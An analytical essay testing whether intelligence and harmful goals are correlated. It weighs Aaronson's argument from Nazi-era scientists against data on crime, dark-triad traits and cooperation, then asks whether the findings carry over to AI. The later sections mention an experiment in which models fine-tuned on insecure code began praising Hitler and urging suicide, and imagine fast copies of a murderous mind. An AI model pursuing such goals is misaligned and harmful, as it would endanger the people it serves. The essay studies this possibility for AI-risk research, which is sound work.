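Aaronson argues that most of the Nazis with doctorates and famous professorships were second-rate and resented their first-rate colleagues. He says the best German scientists, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, found Hitler's ideology contemptible, and he names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Alan Turing and a dozen others he lists, as well as the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morals attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

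This is a claim about frequency. In symbols, it says something like

P(Nazi | leading scientist) < P(Nazi | other scientist)

One brilliant Nazi does not refute the claim that intelligence and decency are correlated, and Aaronson names two himself. A reader of his post replied with more names, including Fritz Haber, the chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War, and the engineers whose rockets were built by concentration camp prisoners. Adding the mathematician Teichmüller would not refute the correlation either. Similarly, no number of decent geniuses like Planck and Hilbert would refute the claim that high intelligence is compatible with terrible goals.

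Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The name is a joke about the word "orthogonal", which means "at right angles", but it also has an exact meaning in statistics. If we draw two traits as arrows in the standard way, the correlation between them is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A right angle gives a correlation of zero, 80 degrees gives about 0.17, and 70 degrees about 0.34. So even a pretty large angle can make a real difference. If the correlation between ability and decency were about 0.2, then under the bell curves discussed earlier, there would be only a quarter as many people among both the most able and the most harmful as there would be under independence.

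### Does education improve people's goals?

Aaronson also argues, without relying on the war, that ability and goals are related in practice. If they weren't, he says, it would be good to educate people who already shared our values and bad to educate anyone else, because education would only make them better at getting what they wanted. But he thinks education has also improved what people want, widening their sympathies and helping to bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

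He concedes that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to other countries, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. The concession is consistent with his argument, which is about the overall effect of education.

A weakness of the argument is that it equates education with capability, when schools teach children what to admire as well as how to do things. Nazi schools taught both, and their pupils presumably learned worse goals even as their arithmetic improved. If schooling in liberal countries has made people kinder, the cause may be the content of the lessons rather than the added skill.

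Another reader pointed out that someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect education to improve people, if human brains in particular happen to be built so that learning usually has that effect. A third reader argued that knowledge could be good in itself even if bad people use it to do harm. Aaronson accepted this, but added that a believer in the thesis would have to ask what people want before deciding whether educating them is useful.

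In the same discussion he said that, in his experience, kindliness has no correlation at all with education or intelligence, but making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations correlates with both. The second claim seems plausible, since a new situation takes some working out. But the distinction changes what his argument is about, because kindliness is much closer to a final goal, while working out what to do in a new situation is largely a matter of capability. Two equally kind people might hear the same propaganda in 1933, and the cleverer one might be quicker to see that it was false. Able people would then behave better on average even if their final goals were no better than anyone else's.

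### Who had a choice?

The Allies gained many excellent scientists. This is evidence about the scientists' goals only if they chose a side because of those goals, but most of those who left Germany had lost their jobs because of their ancestry.

On 7 April 1933 the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which also covered university staff. According to the Center for Jewish History's *Between Antisemitism and Activism*, the law forced out more than 1,300 academics by the end of that year. Grüttner (2022), in *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45*, estimates that the whole purge affected about a fifth of academic staff. The share was much higher at some universities. Berlin lost 35 percent of its faculty between 1933 and 1945, and Frankfurt 37 percent, according to T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime*.

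The law did cover political opponents, so some people lost their posts because of their views. But most lost them because of their descent, whatever their views. *How research and funding were “Aryanised”*, from Germany's main research funding body, the DFG, explains that one Jewish parent or grandparent was enough to make someone "non-Aryan". The DFG's predecessor made all its employees fill in questionnaires about their ancestors. Käte Schabbehard, who worked for its library committee, had to report that her mother's parents were Jewish. She attached a sheet about her stepfather's service in the First World War, presumably hoping it would save her job.

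We also cannot know what the expelled scientists would have done if the regime had wanted them. Haber was a fervent German nationalist who had used his chemistry to serve the army, but he was of Jewish descent and left Germany in 1933. Another reader of Aaronson's post remarked that wanting freedom or safety does not necessarily make a refugee more moral.

The fifteen scientists and mathematicians on Aaronson's Allied list illustrate the problem. Eight of them, including Turing, Robert Oppenheimer and Richard Feynman, were born in Britain or the United States and worked for their own country. Of the other seven, six had at least one Jewish parent. The seventh, Enrico Fermi, left Italy in 1938 after Mussolini's racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Fermi had joined the Fascist party nine years earlier. All seven had strong reasons to avoid Nazi rule whatever they thought about morality.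 (One of them, Lise Meitner, built no weapons for anyone, because she refused to work on the atomic bomb.)

A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a list can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 scientists, 100 of them first-rate. The regime expels 200 because of their ancestry, who happen to include 40 of the first-rate ones. Among those who remain, exactly one in ten at every level of ability becomes a committed Nazi.

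| | First-rate | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expelled | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Stayed and became Nazis | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Stayed and did not | 54 | 666 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Twenty percent of the expelled scientists are first-rate, compared with 7.5 percent of the Nazis. A historian might well conclude that the Nazis were mediocrities and that the best minds were on the other side. Both conclusions would be true, even though ability had no effect on anyone's politics.

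Something like this may have happened in Germany. The historian of science Ute Deichmann surveyed the chemists and biologists of the Nazi period. According to the Minnesota Daily, she found that 25 percent of the chemists and 13 percent of the biologists emigrated or lost their posts, and that the emigrants were on the whole more successful scientists than those who stayed. This supports Aaronson's claim that the Allies got better scientists, but not the further claim that better scientists have better goals.

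Dung retells a stronger version of the argument, in which most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. That seems too generous to the researchers. Planck, Hilbert and Heisenberg all stayed, and Grüttner asks why the dismissed scholars got so little support from colleagues who kept their jobs. In May 1933 the biochemist Otto Meyerhof wrote to a friend in England that the professors were ashamed of the expulsions but were showing unusual cowardice.

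Planck went to see Hitler, without success. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the network of research institutes he headed, then dismissed 126 people, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*. He may well have despised Nazism, as Aaronson says, but a man of his ability and decency still kept running the organisation, which matters if the aim is to predict how able people behave under a murderous government.

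### Who was second-rate?

Aaronson's claim that Nazi professors were mostly second-rate is at least about people who could have chosen otherwise. But knowing that someone was a Nazi may affect how good a scientist or thinker they now seem. Aaronson says he would have expected the philosopher Martin Heidegger to become a Nazi even if he had not known that he did. He may be right, but he said so some ninety years after the fact, and many philosophers rank Heidegger among the most important of the century. If a critic can dismiss every counterexample as second-rate, no evidence could count against the claim.

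A list that somebody else drew up before 1933 avoids this. Seven German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics were alive at the start of that year: Philipp Lenard, Max von Laue, Planck, Johannes Stark, Albert Einstein, James Franck and Gustav Hertz. The last three had Jewish ancestry. Of the other four, Planck and von Laue disliked the regime, and von Laue was unusually open about it. Lenard and Stark were enthusiastic Nazis who had publicly praised Hitler as early as 1924.

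Two out of four is a much higher share than one would expect from Aaronson's argument. He could reply that Lenard and Stark were the resentful men he had in mind, since both had fallen behind modern physics and hated Einstein's success. That description is reasonable, but it relies on a different standard of ability from the Nobel committee's, and he would have to apply that standard to everybody else.

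Four people is also a very small sample. If two in four is the only evidence, the true share among scientists of that rank could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

It is also unclear who should count as a Nazi. Jordan joined the party in 1933. Heisenberg never did, and in 1937 the SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics, but he later led much of Germany's wartime uranium research. If Heisenberg counts because he worked for the regime, so do many other capable scientists who stayed. If only believers count, Aaronson has one fewer exception, and historians have to find out what people privately believed.

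### One war with many causes

A war is a poor experiment because it has only one result. The Allies also had more people, factories and oil than the Axis. A commenter on Aaronson's post saw the outcome as what usually happens when a smaller side fights a larger one, and noted that something very similar had happened in the First World War, before Nazism existed.

Suppose the Allies had a 90 percent chance of winning if decency brought them no extra talent, and a 95 percent chance if it did. Their victory then favours the second possibility by only 95 to 90, or about 1.06 to 1. These numbers are disputable, but if the Allies were likely to win anyway, their victory is weak evidence for Aaronson's explanation.

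The refugee physicists' most famous work, on the atomic bomb, came too late to affect the war with Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test. Radar and codebreaking mattered more in that war. The winning side was also not simply the moral one, since the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, and it fought for Stalin, who had imprisoned and killed many scientists and other intellectuals.

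Very capable scientists also worked for Stalin. Igor Kurchatov directed the project that gave him an atomic bomb in 1949, and Andrei Sakharov joined the work on the hydrogen bomb. It is hard to infer their goals from this work, because refusing was dangerous and many Soviet scientists sincerely believed that their country needed a bomb to deter the Americans. Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Anyone who excuses Soviet scientists because of their fear and patriotism has to consider the same excuses for German ones.

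Part of Aaronson's argument is probably right, since a government that drives out or murders a talented minority will have fewer talented people. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared German science departments that lost staff in the purge with departments whose buildings were damaged by Allied bombs. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, roughly four times the effect of losing a tenth of its facilities.

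Germany's harmful goals made it less capable, which is evidence of dependence between goals and capability, but mainly in states. It doesn't show that greater capability would have given Germany better goals, or that individual scientists with harmful goals were worse at science. The effect also depends on the particular goal. A dictator who wanted to conquer his neighbours but did not care about anyone's ancestry could have kept Einstein's colleagues in their laboratories.

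### What would a fair count look like?

To test Aaronson's claim, a researcher would first need a list of leading scientists that did not depend on how they behaved after 1933. Too few scientists won prizes, but prize nominations or citations in journals from the 1920s would produce a longer list. The comparison group could be less eminent scientists of the same age, in the same subjects and often the same departments.

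The researcher would then have to set aside everyone the regime expelled because of their ancestry. Historians have already done much of this work. Grüttner and Kinas, in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*, reconstructed the expulsions from university archives. Grüttner has also published 1,300 short biographies of dismissed scholars, covering all 23 German universities that existed in 1933. For scientists who went abroad, a refugee organisation compiled a list in 1936 to help them find work. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* used it to trace the careers of 129 physicists. These sources cover people who were forced out, so somebody would still have to study the majority who were not.

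The researcher would need to know what options those people had. A famous physicist could expect offers from abroad, while an unknown lecturer with three children might have had nowhere to go. The expulsions also opened up many jobs, which young academics quickly filled, and a mediocre scientist had more to gain from joining the party than one who already had a chair. If the count found fewer Nazis among the best scientists, this might show only that they had less need of the party. But governments court famous people, so some of the best may have faced more temptation.

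Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counted as supporting the regime. Party membership is easy to check, but many members were careerists. Denouncing a colleague or using slave labour is better evidence of harmful goals, but was much rarer. Whoever judged each scientist's conduct should not know how eminent the scientist was, since it is tempting to make excuses for brilliant people.

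Finally, the researcher needs enough people. Suppose 30 percent of ordinary scientists supported the regime and 20 percent of leading ones did. Among 50 leading scientists, the researcher would find about ten supporters, and the true share could still be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent. The researcher would need around 290 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few people would call that many scientists in one country "leading", so the researcher might have to include other countries or accept a lower standard of eminence.

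### Was Aaronson attacking the right thesis?

A forum reply to Aaronson argued that he had mistaken the orthogonality thesis for a stronger claim, since the thesis allows intelligence and goals to be correlated in particular systems. GPT-4, for example, learned from human writing, so its abilities and apparent values are surely connected. But nothing guarantees such a connection in the next system, and designers who want one have to build it in.

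That account of Bostrom's thesis is correct, but it is a weak objection to Aaronson, who told Yudkowsky that he was "fully on board" if the thesis was only an existence claim. Aaronson was attacking the idea that ability makes no practical difference to goals, and people who estimate the risk from AI need to know whether it is true. In 2025 he described the human version of the thesis as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make someone any less likely to become a Nazi. That belief is a claim of statistical independence, which defenders of Bostrom's thesis do not have to accept.

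Dung does not dispute the history, but answers Aaronson with the football team argument, which is that an agent usually has no reason to give up a goal it already has. This explains how a very intelligent mind could stay harmful, but not how often one would start out harmful, and Dung leaves open how hard it is to give an AI good goals. So Dung could be right that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals even if Aaronson is right about how most clever people behave.

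Aaronson's view implies that AI could give bad people the ability they lack, which is less comforting than he intended. A reader of the post raised this worry, which is much the same as Amodei's. Aaronson said in the comments that, for the near future, he worried much more about terrible people misusing AI than about AI with terrible intentions of its own.

### How his view has changed

In 2023 Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. A reader asked why he was confident that powerful AIs would have human-like values. He answered that he was far from confident, and that his analogies only lowered his estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world. The reader replied that this still did not justify anything near 98 percent confidence.

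Two years later, in *The Evil Vector* (2025), Aaronson found a different reason for hope. He discussed an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write computer code with security holes. The models then began to praise Hitler and urge users to kill themselves, although nobody had trained them to. Aaronson took this to mean that the models had learned a single direction running from good to evil, so pushing them towards good behaviour in one area might improve their behaviour everywhere. He added that the models had presumably picked this up from human writing, and might only have learned to play good and evil characters. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the result good news, but only to a minor degree.

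The experiment is about how one kind of bad behaviour goes with another. It doesn't show that more capable models behave better, which we would expect if the argument about scientists were right.

By May 2025 Aaronson sounded less sure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a draft of the book of that name, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He then discussed the thesis with Soares at a conference in Berkeley. *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* mentions the conversation but does not describe what either of them argued.

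He had become much more worried about AI by then. In the post about the book, he said he was fully convinced that governments should take a more cautious approach and wished he had reached this position earlier. He attributed the change to the progress of AI and the quality of the book's arguments. Neither reason concerned the scientists of the 1930s, and he did not withdraw what he had written about them.

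## What do measurements of people show about ability and harmful conduct?

Nobody has made the count needed to check Aaronson's claim about scientists, but much better data exist for ordinary crime. To check whether ability and harmful conduct are independent, a researcher has to measure both in a whole population or a representative sample of one. Researchers can come close to this for men in the Nordic countries, because the armies there tested nearly all men at eighteen and the scores can be linked to criminal records.

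### Swedish conscripts and their brothers

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The army's test scored each man from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. The researchers looked for convictions for violent crimes up to 2009, including assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual offences.

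Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6 percent had a violent conviction. The convicted men had an average ability score of 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the rest. In the study's statistical model, the rate of violent conviction is roughly 20 percent among men with the lowest score and roughly 1 percent among those with the highest. Both estimates are slightly too high, but ability and violent convictions are clearly not independent in this population.

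There were still exceptions. About 4 percent of people get the top score on a scale like this, which would be some 28,000 of the men in this study. If slightly fewer than 1 percent of those top scorers had a violent conviction, the study included more than 200 very able violent offenders, enough to compile a list of examples.

A bad home might cause both low scores and violence. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town hardly changed the link between scores and violence, but comparing brothers who grew up together reduced its coefficient from −0.19 to −0.10. If a man has a 6 percent chance of a violent conviction, the first coefficient gives an unrelated man who scores four points higher a chance of about 1 percent, while the second gives a brother who scores four points higher a chance of about 2.5 percent.

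Part of this drop comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so luck on the day accounts for more of the difference between their scores than it does between unrelated people. Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors alone would probably have reduced the coefficient only to between −0.17 and −0.14. They concluded that families explain some of the link, but not most of it. They could not rule out other traits, such as impulsiveness, which brothers share to about the same degree as intelligence.

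### How income and detection affect the figures

*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) found a similar pattern among Norwegian men born from 1977 to 1981. At the peak age for a first criminal charge, the risk was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the crime. The difference was largest for theft and violence and smallest for alcohol and drug offences.

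Charges and convictions record only the people whom the police catch. For any level of ability,

P(charged) = P(offends) × P(charged | offends)

Suppose 10 percent of able people and 10 percent of less able people commit crimes, but the police charge half of the less able offenders and a tenth of the able ones. The register will then list 5 percent of the less able and 1 percent of the able, a fivefold difference even though both groups offended at the same rate. Frisell and colleagues think a similar effect probably explains part of their own result, since more intelligent offenders may be harder to identify and better at lying to the police.

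Unequal chances of being charged probably don't explain the whole Norwegian difference. For that, the police would have to charge the least able offenders 6 to 17 times as often as the most able. Galloway and Pudney also cite a New Zealand study by Moffitt and Silva, who asked young people directly about their offences. Caught and uncaught offenders had about the same average IQ, and both groups scored lower than people who had not offended.

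If clever people can expect to evade the police, they also have more reason to commit crime. Their skill at evasion therefore makes the link between low ability and crime look stronger in the records than it is, while weakening the real link. In Galloway and Pudney's model, evasion could conceivably even reverse the real link.

Their model also shows how income could link ability to crime. A teenager weighs the money from crime against the lost schooling and the risk of a criminal record. Able teenagers usually have more to lose because they can expect better-paid legal jobs. Two teenagers can therefore want money equally and care equally little about their victims, yet only the less able one will steal. A researcher who compared their criminal records might think that the abler teenager had better goals. The explanation works best for theft and is less convincing for violence, which seldom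 brings in money, although a conviction for assault can also ruin a career.

Ability also affects which crimes people have the opportunity to commit. Embezzling from a company, for example, requires access to its accounts, which able people are more likely to have. The Norwegian figures leave out some white-collar offences because they were too rare to analyse. Including them would barely change the number of offenders, but one large fraud can cost more than thousands of shoplifting cases.

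### Dark personality traits

A personality test can detect ruthlessness in people who have never broken the law. Psychologists often measure three traits called the dark triad: narcissism (self-importance and a need to dominate), Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (a lack of remorse and empathy, often with impulsive or criminal behaviour).

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants and found average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits ranging from −0.05 to 0.03. It found no support for either of two plausible ideas, that clever people might find it easier to get away with exploiting others, or that less clever people might turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by other means.

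They left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their samples probably included few people like those behind the Swedish result. Most participants lived in the United States or Canada, and many studies relied on participants to describe themselves, which manipulative people may not do honestly. The results also varied between samples. For example, Machiavellianism was associated with slightly higher intelligence among students but slightly lower intelligence among other adults.

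Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, analysed 143 studies, many of them of offenders. Machiavellianism and narcissism had no clear relation to intelligence. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence, which Michels considers too small to matter in practice. That seems right for most purposes, but if intelligence and psychopathy both followed bell curves, the most intelligent 2.3 percent of people would be about a third less likely to be among the most psychopathic 2.3 percent than if the two traits were independent.

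Intelligence was negatively linked to the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime, but unrelated to the part that covers superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulating others. More intelligent people seem to be less prone to reckless lawbreaking without being less manipulative, so the personality studies may not conflict with the crime studies.

Michels also obtained the original data from seven studies, with 966 participants. Within most of these studies the correlation was about −0.1, but when Michels pooled the participants it was −0.32. One possible reason is that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. Another is that the studies differed in both average intelligence and average psychopathy, which can create a correlation in the pooled data, as it did in the two imaginary countries. Michels puts more trust in the larger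 analysis.

*Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (2024) mentions a newer meta-analysis, by Stanek and Ones, that did find a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Clearer Thinking reports on its website that in a sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs scored lower on narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24). The narcissism result fits neither of the large analyses, so it may be peculiar to that sample.

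The sadism result would be more interesting if it held up, because enjoying other people's suffering is closer to having harm as a final goal than anything in the dark triad. A narcissist may want admiration, and a Machiavellian may want money, promotion, or the success of a good cause. Their traits describe what they are willing to do to others to get what they want.

### Cooperation without kinder motives

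Experiments can better separate conduct from goals, because the experimenter sets the payoff for each choice. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested students on pattern puzzles and invited them back two days later to play games for money. In the main comparison, they put high scorers in one session and low scorers in another, without telling them why. A total of 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

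The most important game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. They got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. Someone who betrayed a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately, but could lose 23 points in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

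High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, cooperation had risen to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among low scorers. Low scorers were more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement to gain 2 points.

The high scorers did not seem to be kinder than the low scorers. When Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, both groups mostly failed to cooperate, except in one session of high scorers. In a game where betraying a partner brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated about equally well.

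This is good evidence that ability can improve people's conduct without improving their goals. Both high and low scorers wanted points, but the high scorers were better at seeing how to get them.

A later experiment shows how easily the result can change. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told some players roughly how their own test score compared with their partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the abler players then cooperated less with less able partners, apparently because they did not trust them to cooperate in return. The less able players more often got the 12 points that go to someone whose partner has defected. In another game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. Abler players who knew how the scores compared tried to force their own preference. They stopped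 when the less favoured player stood to get much less, perhaps because they expected more resistance.

### Why organised atrocity is different

These studies all cover acts that one or two people can carry out, such as punching a stranger, but Eichmann needed trains, guards and the cooperation of other offices to deport 437,000 people. Groups of able people are better at sustaining cooperation, which helps a ministry organise a massacre as much as a vaccination campaign.

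Criminal records are also a poor measure of harmful conduct when the state orders it. Deporting Jews was German policy in 1944, so no German court would have convicted Eichmann for it. Conviction records from those years would have included people who hid Jews but not the officials who deported them.

The traits that lead to ordinary convictions may keep people out of high office. An impulsive man who gets into fights is unlikely to rise far in a civil service, though a charming and manipulative one may do well, and Michels found no link between that side of psychopathy and intelligence. So even a strong link between ability and a clean criminal record would not show that able officials are less willing to take part in an atrocity.

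Ability also helps people reach positions from which they can organise one. As a rough calculation,

P(organises an atrocity) = P(willing) × P(reaches high office | willing)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one able person in a thousand is willing to organise an atrocity, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else. Suppose also that willing people organise one if and only if they reach high office, and that 1 percent of the willing able people reach it, compared with 0.01 percent of the other willing people. Then one able person in 100,000 would organise an atrocity, compared with one in a million of everyone else. Able people would be ten times more likely to organise an atrocity despite being ten times less likely to be willing.

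### Fewer perpetrators, more harm

Able perpetrators can do more damage, which also matters when a whole society becomes more able. Suppose that in a society of 100,000, 6 percent of people of ordinary ability do serious harm, compared with 1 percent of able people. Each ordinary perpetrator does one unit of harm, and each able one does twenty. Then better schools or nutrition raise the number of able people from 10,000 to 50,000, and nothing else changes.

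| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People of ordinary ability | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Able people | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| People who do serious harm | 5,500 | 3,500 |
| Total units of harm | 7,400 | 13,000 |

The number of perpetrators falls by more than a third, but total harm rises by about three quarters. Able people in this example are one-sixth as likely as ordinary people to do harm, so total harm rises only if each able perpetrator does more than six times as much harm as an ordinary one.

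In ordinary violence, the worst offenders may not have high average ability, since killing one person takes little skill. The Swedish men convicted of homicide had an average ability score of 3.6, slightly below the 3.8 for all violent offenders, so there is no sign that the ablest men committed the worst crimes.

Organised violence seems to be different. *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) examines the biographies of Palestinian suicide bombers. Terrorist organisations gave older and better-educated bombers more important targets, and these bombers failed less often and tended to cause more casualties. Education is only a rough measure of ability, and older bombers may have been steadier for reasons that have little to do with education or ability. The study also compares bombers only with one another, so it is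 evidence about how much harm they did, not about how likely educated people are to become bombers.

An official with a state behind him can do far more harm than a man who kills someone in a fight, but a study that counted offenders would count each of them once. Almost 120,000 Jews were deported from the Netherlands while Seyss-Inquart governed it, and most of them did not survive. The country had about nine million people. At one murder a year for every 100,000 people, a typical rate for western Europe in recent decades, it would take about 1,300 years to reach 120,000 murders. Seyss-Inquart did not act alone, and another governor might have done much the same, so it would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to his abilities.

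### Criminals and rockets

One commenter in an online forum used criminology to argue that the orthogonality thesis does not hold for people. The commenter said that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes and are less violent, and that defenders of the thesis had not engaged enough with this research. The commenter was disputing a strong version of the thesis, which holds that intelligence and values are too weakly correlated for anyone to count on a superhuman AI having roughly human values. However, the commenter accepted that there were good philosophical reasons to believe this version about AI.

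Another commenter replied that the correlation is real but that nobody should extrapolate it to superintelligence. The commenter compared this to rockets. Large ones like the Saturn V Moon rocket blow up less often than the smaller ones that start-ups build, but it would be foolish to assume that a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V would be safe because of its size.

The first commenter answered that large rockets are safer because an explosion would cost more, so their builders spend more on testing. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than others, so the correlation in people must have some other explanation, which defenders of the thesis ought to provide.

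Wages, courts and partners who can retaliate may all lead able people to behave better without having better goals, and the studies give these explanations some support. But nobody has shown that they account for the whole correlation between ability and better conduct, and some of it may come from a difference in what people want.

As the rocket comparison suggests, a pattern can also change outside the range in which people observed it. The link between intelligence and crime may change somewhat even within the human range. Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, examined Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, puts their number at more than 20,000, nearly all the men born in Finland that year. The link was close to a straight line for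 most of them, but there were signs of a curve at the very lowest and highest levels of ability. The Swedish study cannot show much about the high end of that curve, because its scale stopped at 9.

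## Do conclusions about people carry over to AI systems?

Göring was both capable and murderous, but using him as evidence about AI requires showing that a machine could have a mind like his. One such machine would be enough to establish the compatibility claim for AI. Correlations are harder to carry over because they describe populations, and the young men the Swedish army tested have little in common with AI models.

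### Copying a perpetrator's brain

The shortest route from a human perpetrator to an AI is a digital copy of his brain. Armstrong's draft of *General purpose intelligence* treats people as algorithms that involve some chance, and on that view the argument runs like this:

1. Göring's abilities and goals depended on what his brain did.
2. Brains obey physical laws, which a powerful enough computer could simulate.
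3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of his brain would therefore have his abilities and his goals.
4. So a machine can be both highly capable and murderous.

People who believe that the mind depends on a soul, or on physics that no computer can imitate, will reject step 1 or step 2. Others have few grounds to object. The simulation need not be conscious, since it only has to plan and choose as Göring did. It also doesn't matter that nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, or that Göring's brain no longer exists, because the claim is about what could exist.

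A copy could also outdo the original in some respects. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Its owner could also run thousands of copies at once, although they might cooperate badly because each would presumably want wealth and rank for itself.

Armstrong gives another argument that AI could have harmful goals, and it doesn't depend on examples of human perpetrators. He describes an "anti-agent", which wants only to frustrate another agent's plans, as vengeful people sometimes do. Helping a charity and sabotaging it take much the same knowledge, so anyone who thinks people could build a brilliant and benevolent AI will find it hard to explain why they couldn't build an equally brilliant one to frustrate its plans.

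Companies don't build AI in either of these ways, so neither argument helps to predict what their systems will want.

### Could minds become good above the human range?

A machine copy of Göring would think the way he did, however fast it ran. Someone can therefore accept that such a machine is possible and still believe that a mind far above the human range would grasp moral truths that no perpetrator grasped, and would act on them.

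*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends this view by imagining a mind ten million times smarter than von Neumann. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone thinks. An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and logic, whose truths can't be observed under a microscope. The essay argues that if moral truths are similar, the AI would discover them too. A few clever people deny evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to do the same.

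The essay gives moral realism a probability of about 85 percent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 percent. If this argument is the only reason to doubt the thesis, these estimates imply a roughly 59 percent chance that, given realism, a superintelligence would discover the moral truths and act on them. That is high for a prediction about the motives of a mind unlike any that has existed.

One reader of the essay compared morality to geometry. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed obviously true for two thousand years, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A machine that started from different moral assumptions might likewise reason without error to conclusions that people would call evil. A moral realist can answer that only one set of assumptions is correct. But nobody can check a moral assumption the way physicists can measure space to find out which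 geometry describes it.

A comment on Armstrong's draft contains a more interesting version of the objection. Suppose an AI cannot improve itself beyond a certain point without "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can state precisely. Suppose also that any mind with this ability reliably adopts one particular goal. Then every AI above that point would have the goal, and an AI that could not see why it should adopt the goal could not improve itself past that point.

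Armstrong replied that people don't know enough about philosophy to rule out such convergence or to call it likely. He had only meant to show that it was very unlikely, and the commenter thought even that was too strong.

Another reader asked what was special about philosophy, since few people would find it plausible that mathematical ability made all minds want the same thing. The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, and that the same people tend to be drawn to both. The commenter added that philosophers dislike arbitrary distinctions, so an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. A third reader objected that if an agent already knows its goal, making its goals less arbitrary does nothing to achieve it.

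The third reader's objection is strong for an agent with one clearly defined goal but weaker for people, whose goals are vague and conflicting. AI systems might resemble people in this way.

Even if such a threshold exists, it would protect people only if AI reached it before becoming dangerous. Göring did enormous harm with ordinary human intelligence and the power of a state. Thousands of fast copies of someone like him could do as much harm or more while still being far less intelligent than they would need to be to discover the true morality.

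### Knowing what is right without wanting it

Dung's football team argument implies that a superintelligence could discover that killing people is wrong and write better ethics papers than any philosopher, yet still have no motive to spare anyone.

Some philosophers accept strong moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Dung discusses an argument from Häggström that combines internalism with moral realism and the claim that moral truths are knowable. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

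Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 percent of the specialists on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligent beings will do. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist would say that the professor is using moral words without making real moral judgments. The internalist would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but this would not make the machine any less deadly.

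This reply works well against an argument about the meaning of "judgment", but less well against the comment about philosophical ability, which is a guess about cause and effect. If the skill a mind needs in order to keep improving also changes what it wants, what philosophers call the result doesn't matter. Dung recognises that someone could undermine the orthogonality thesis by showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

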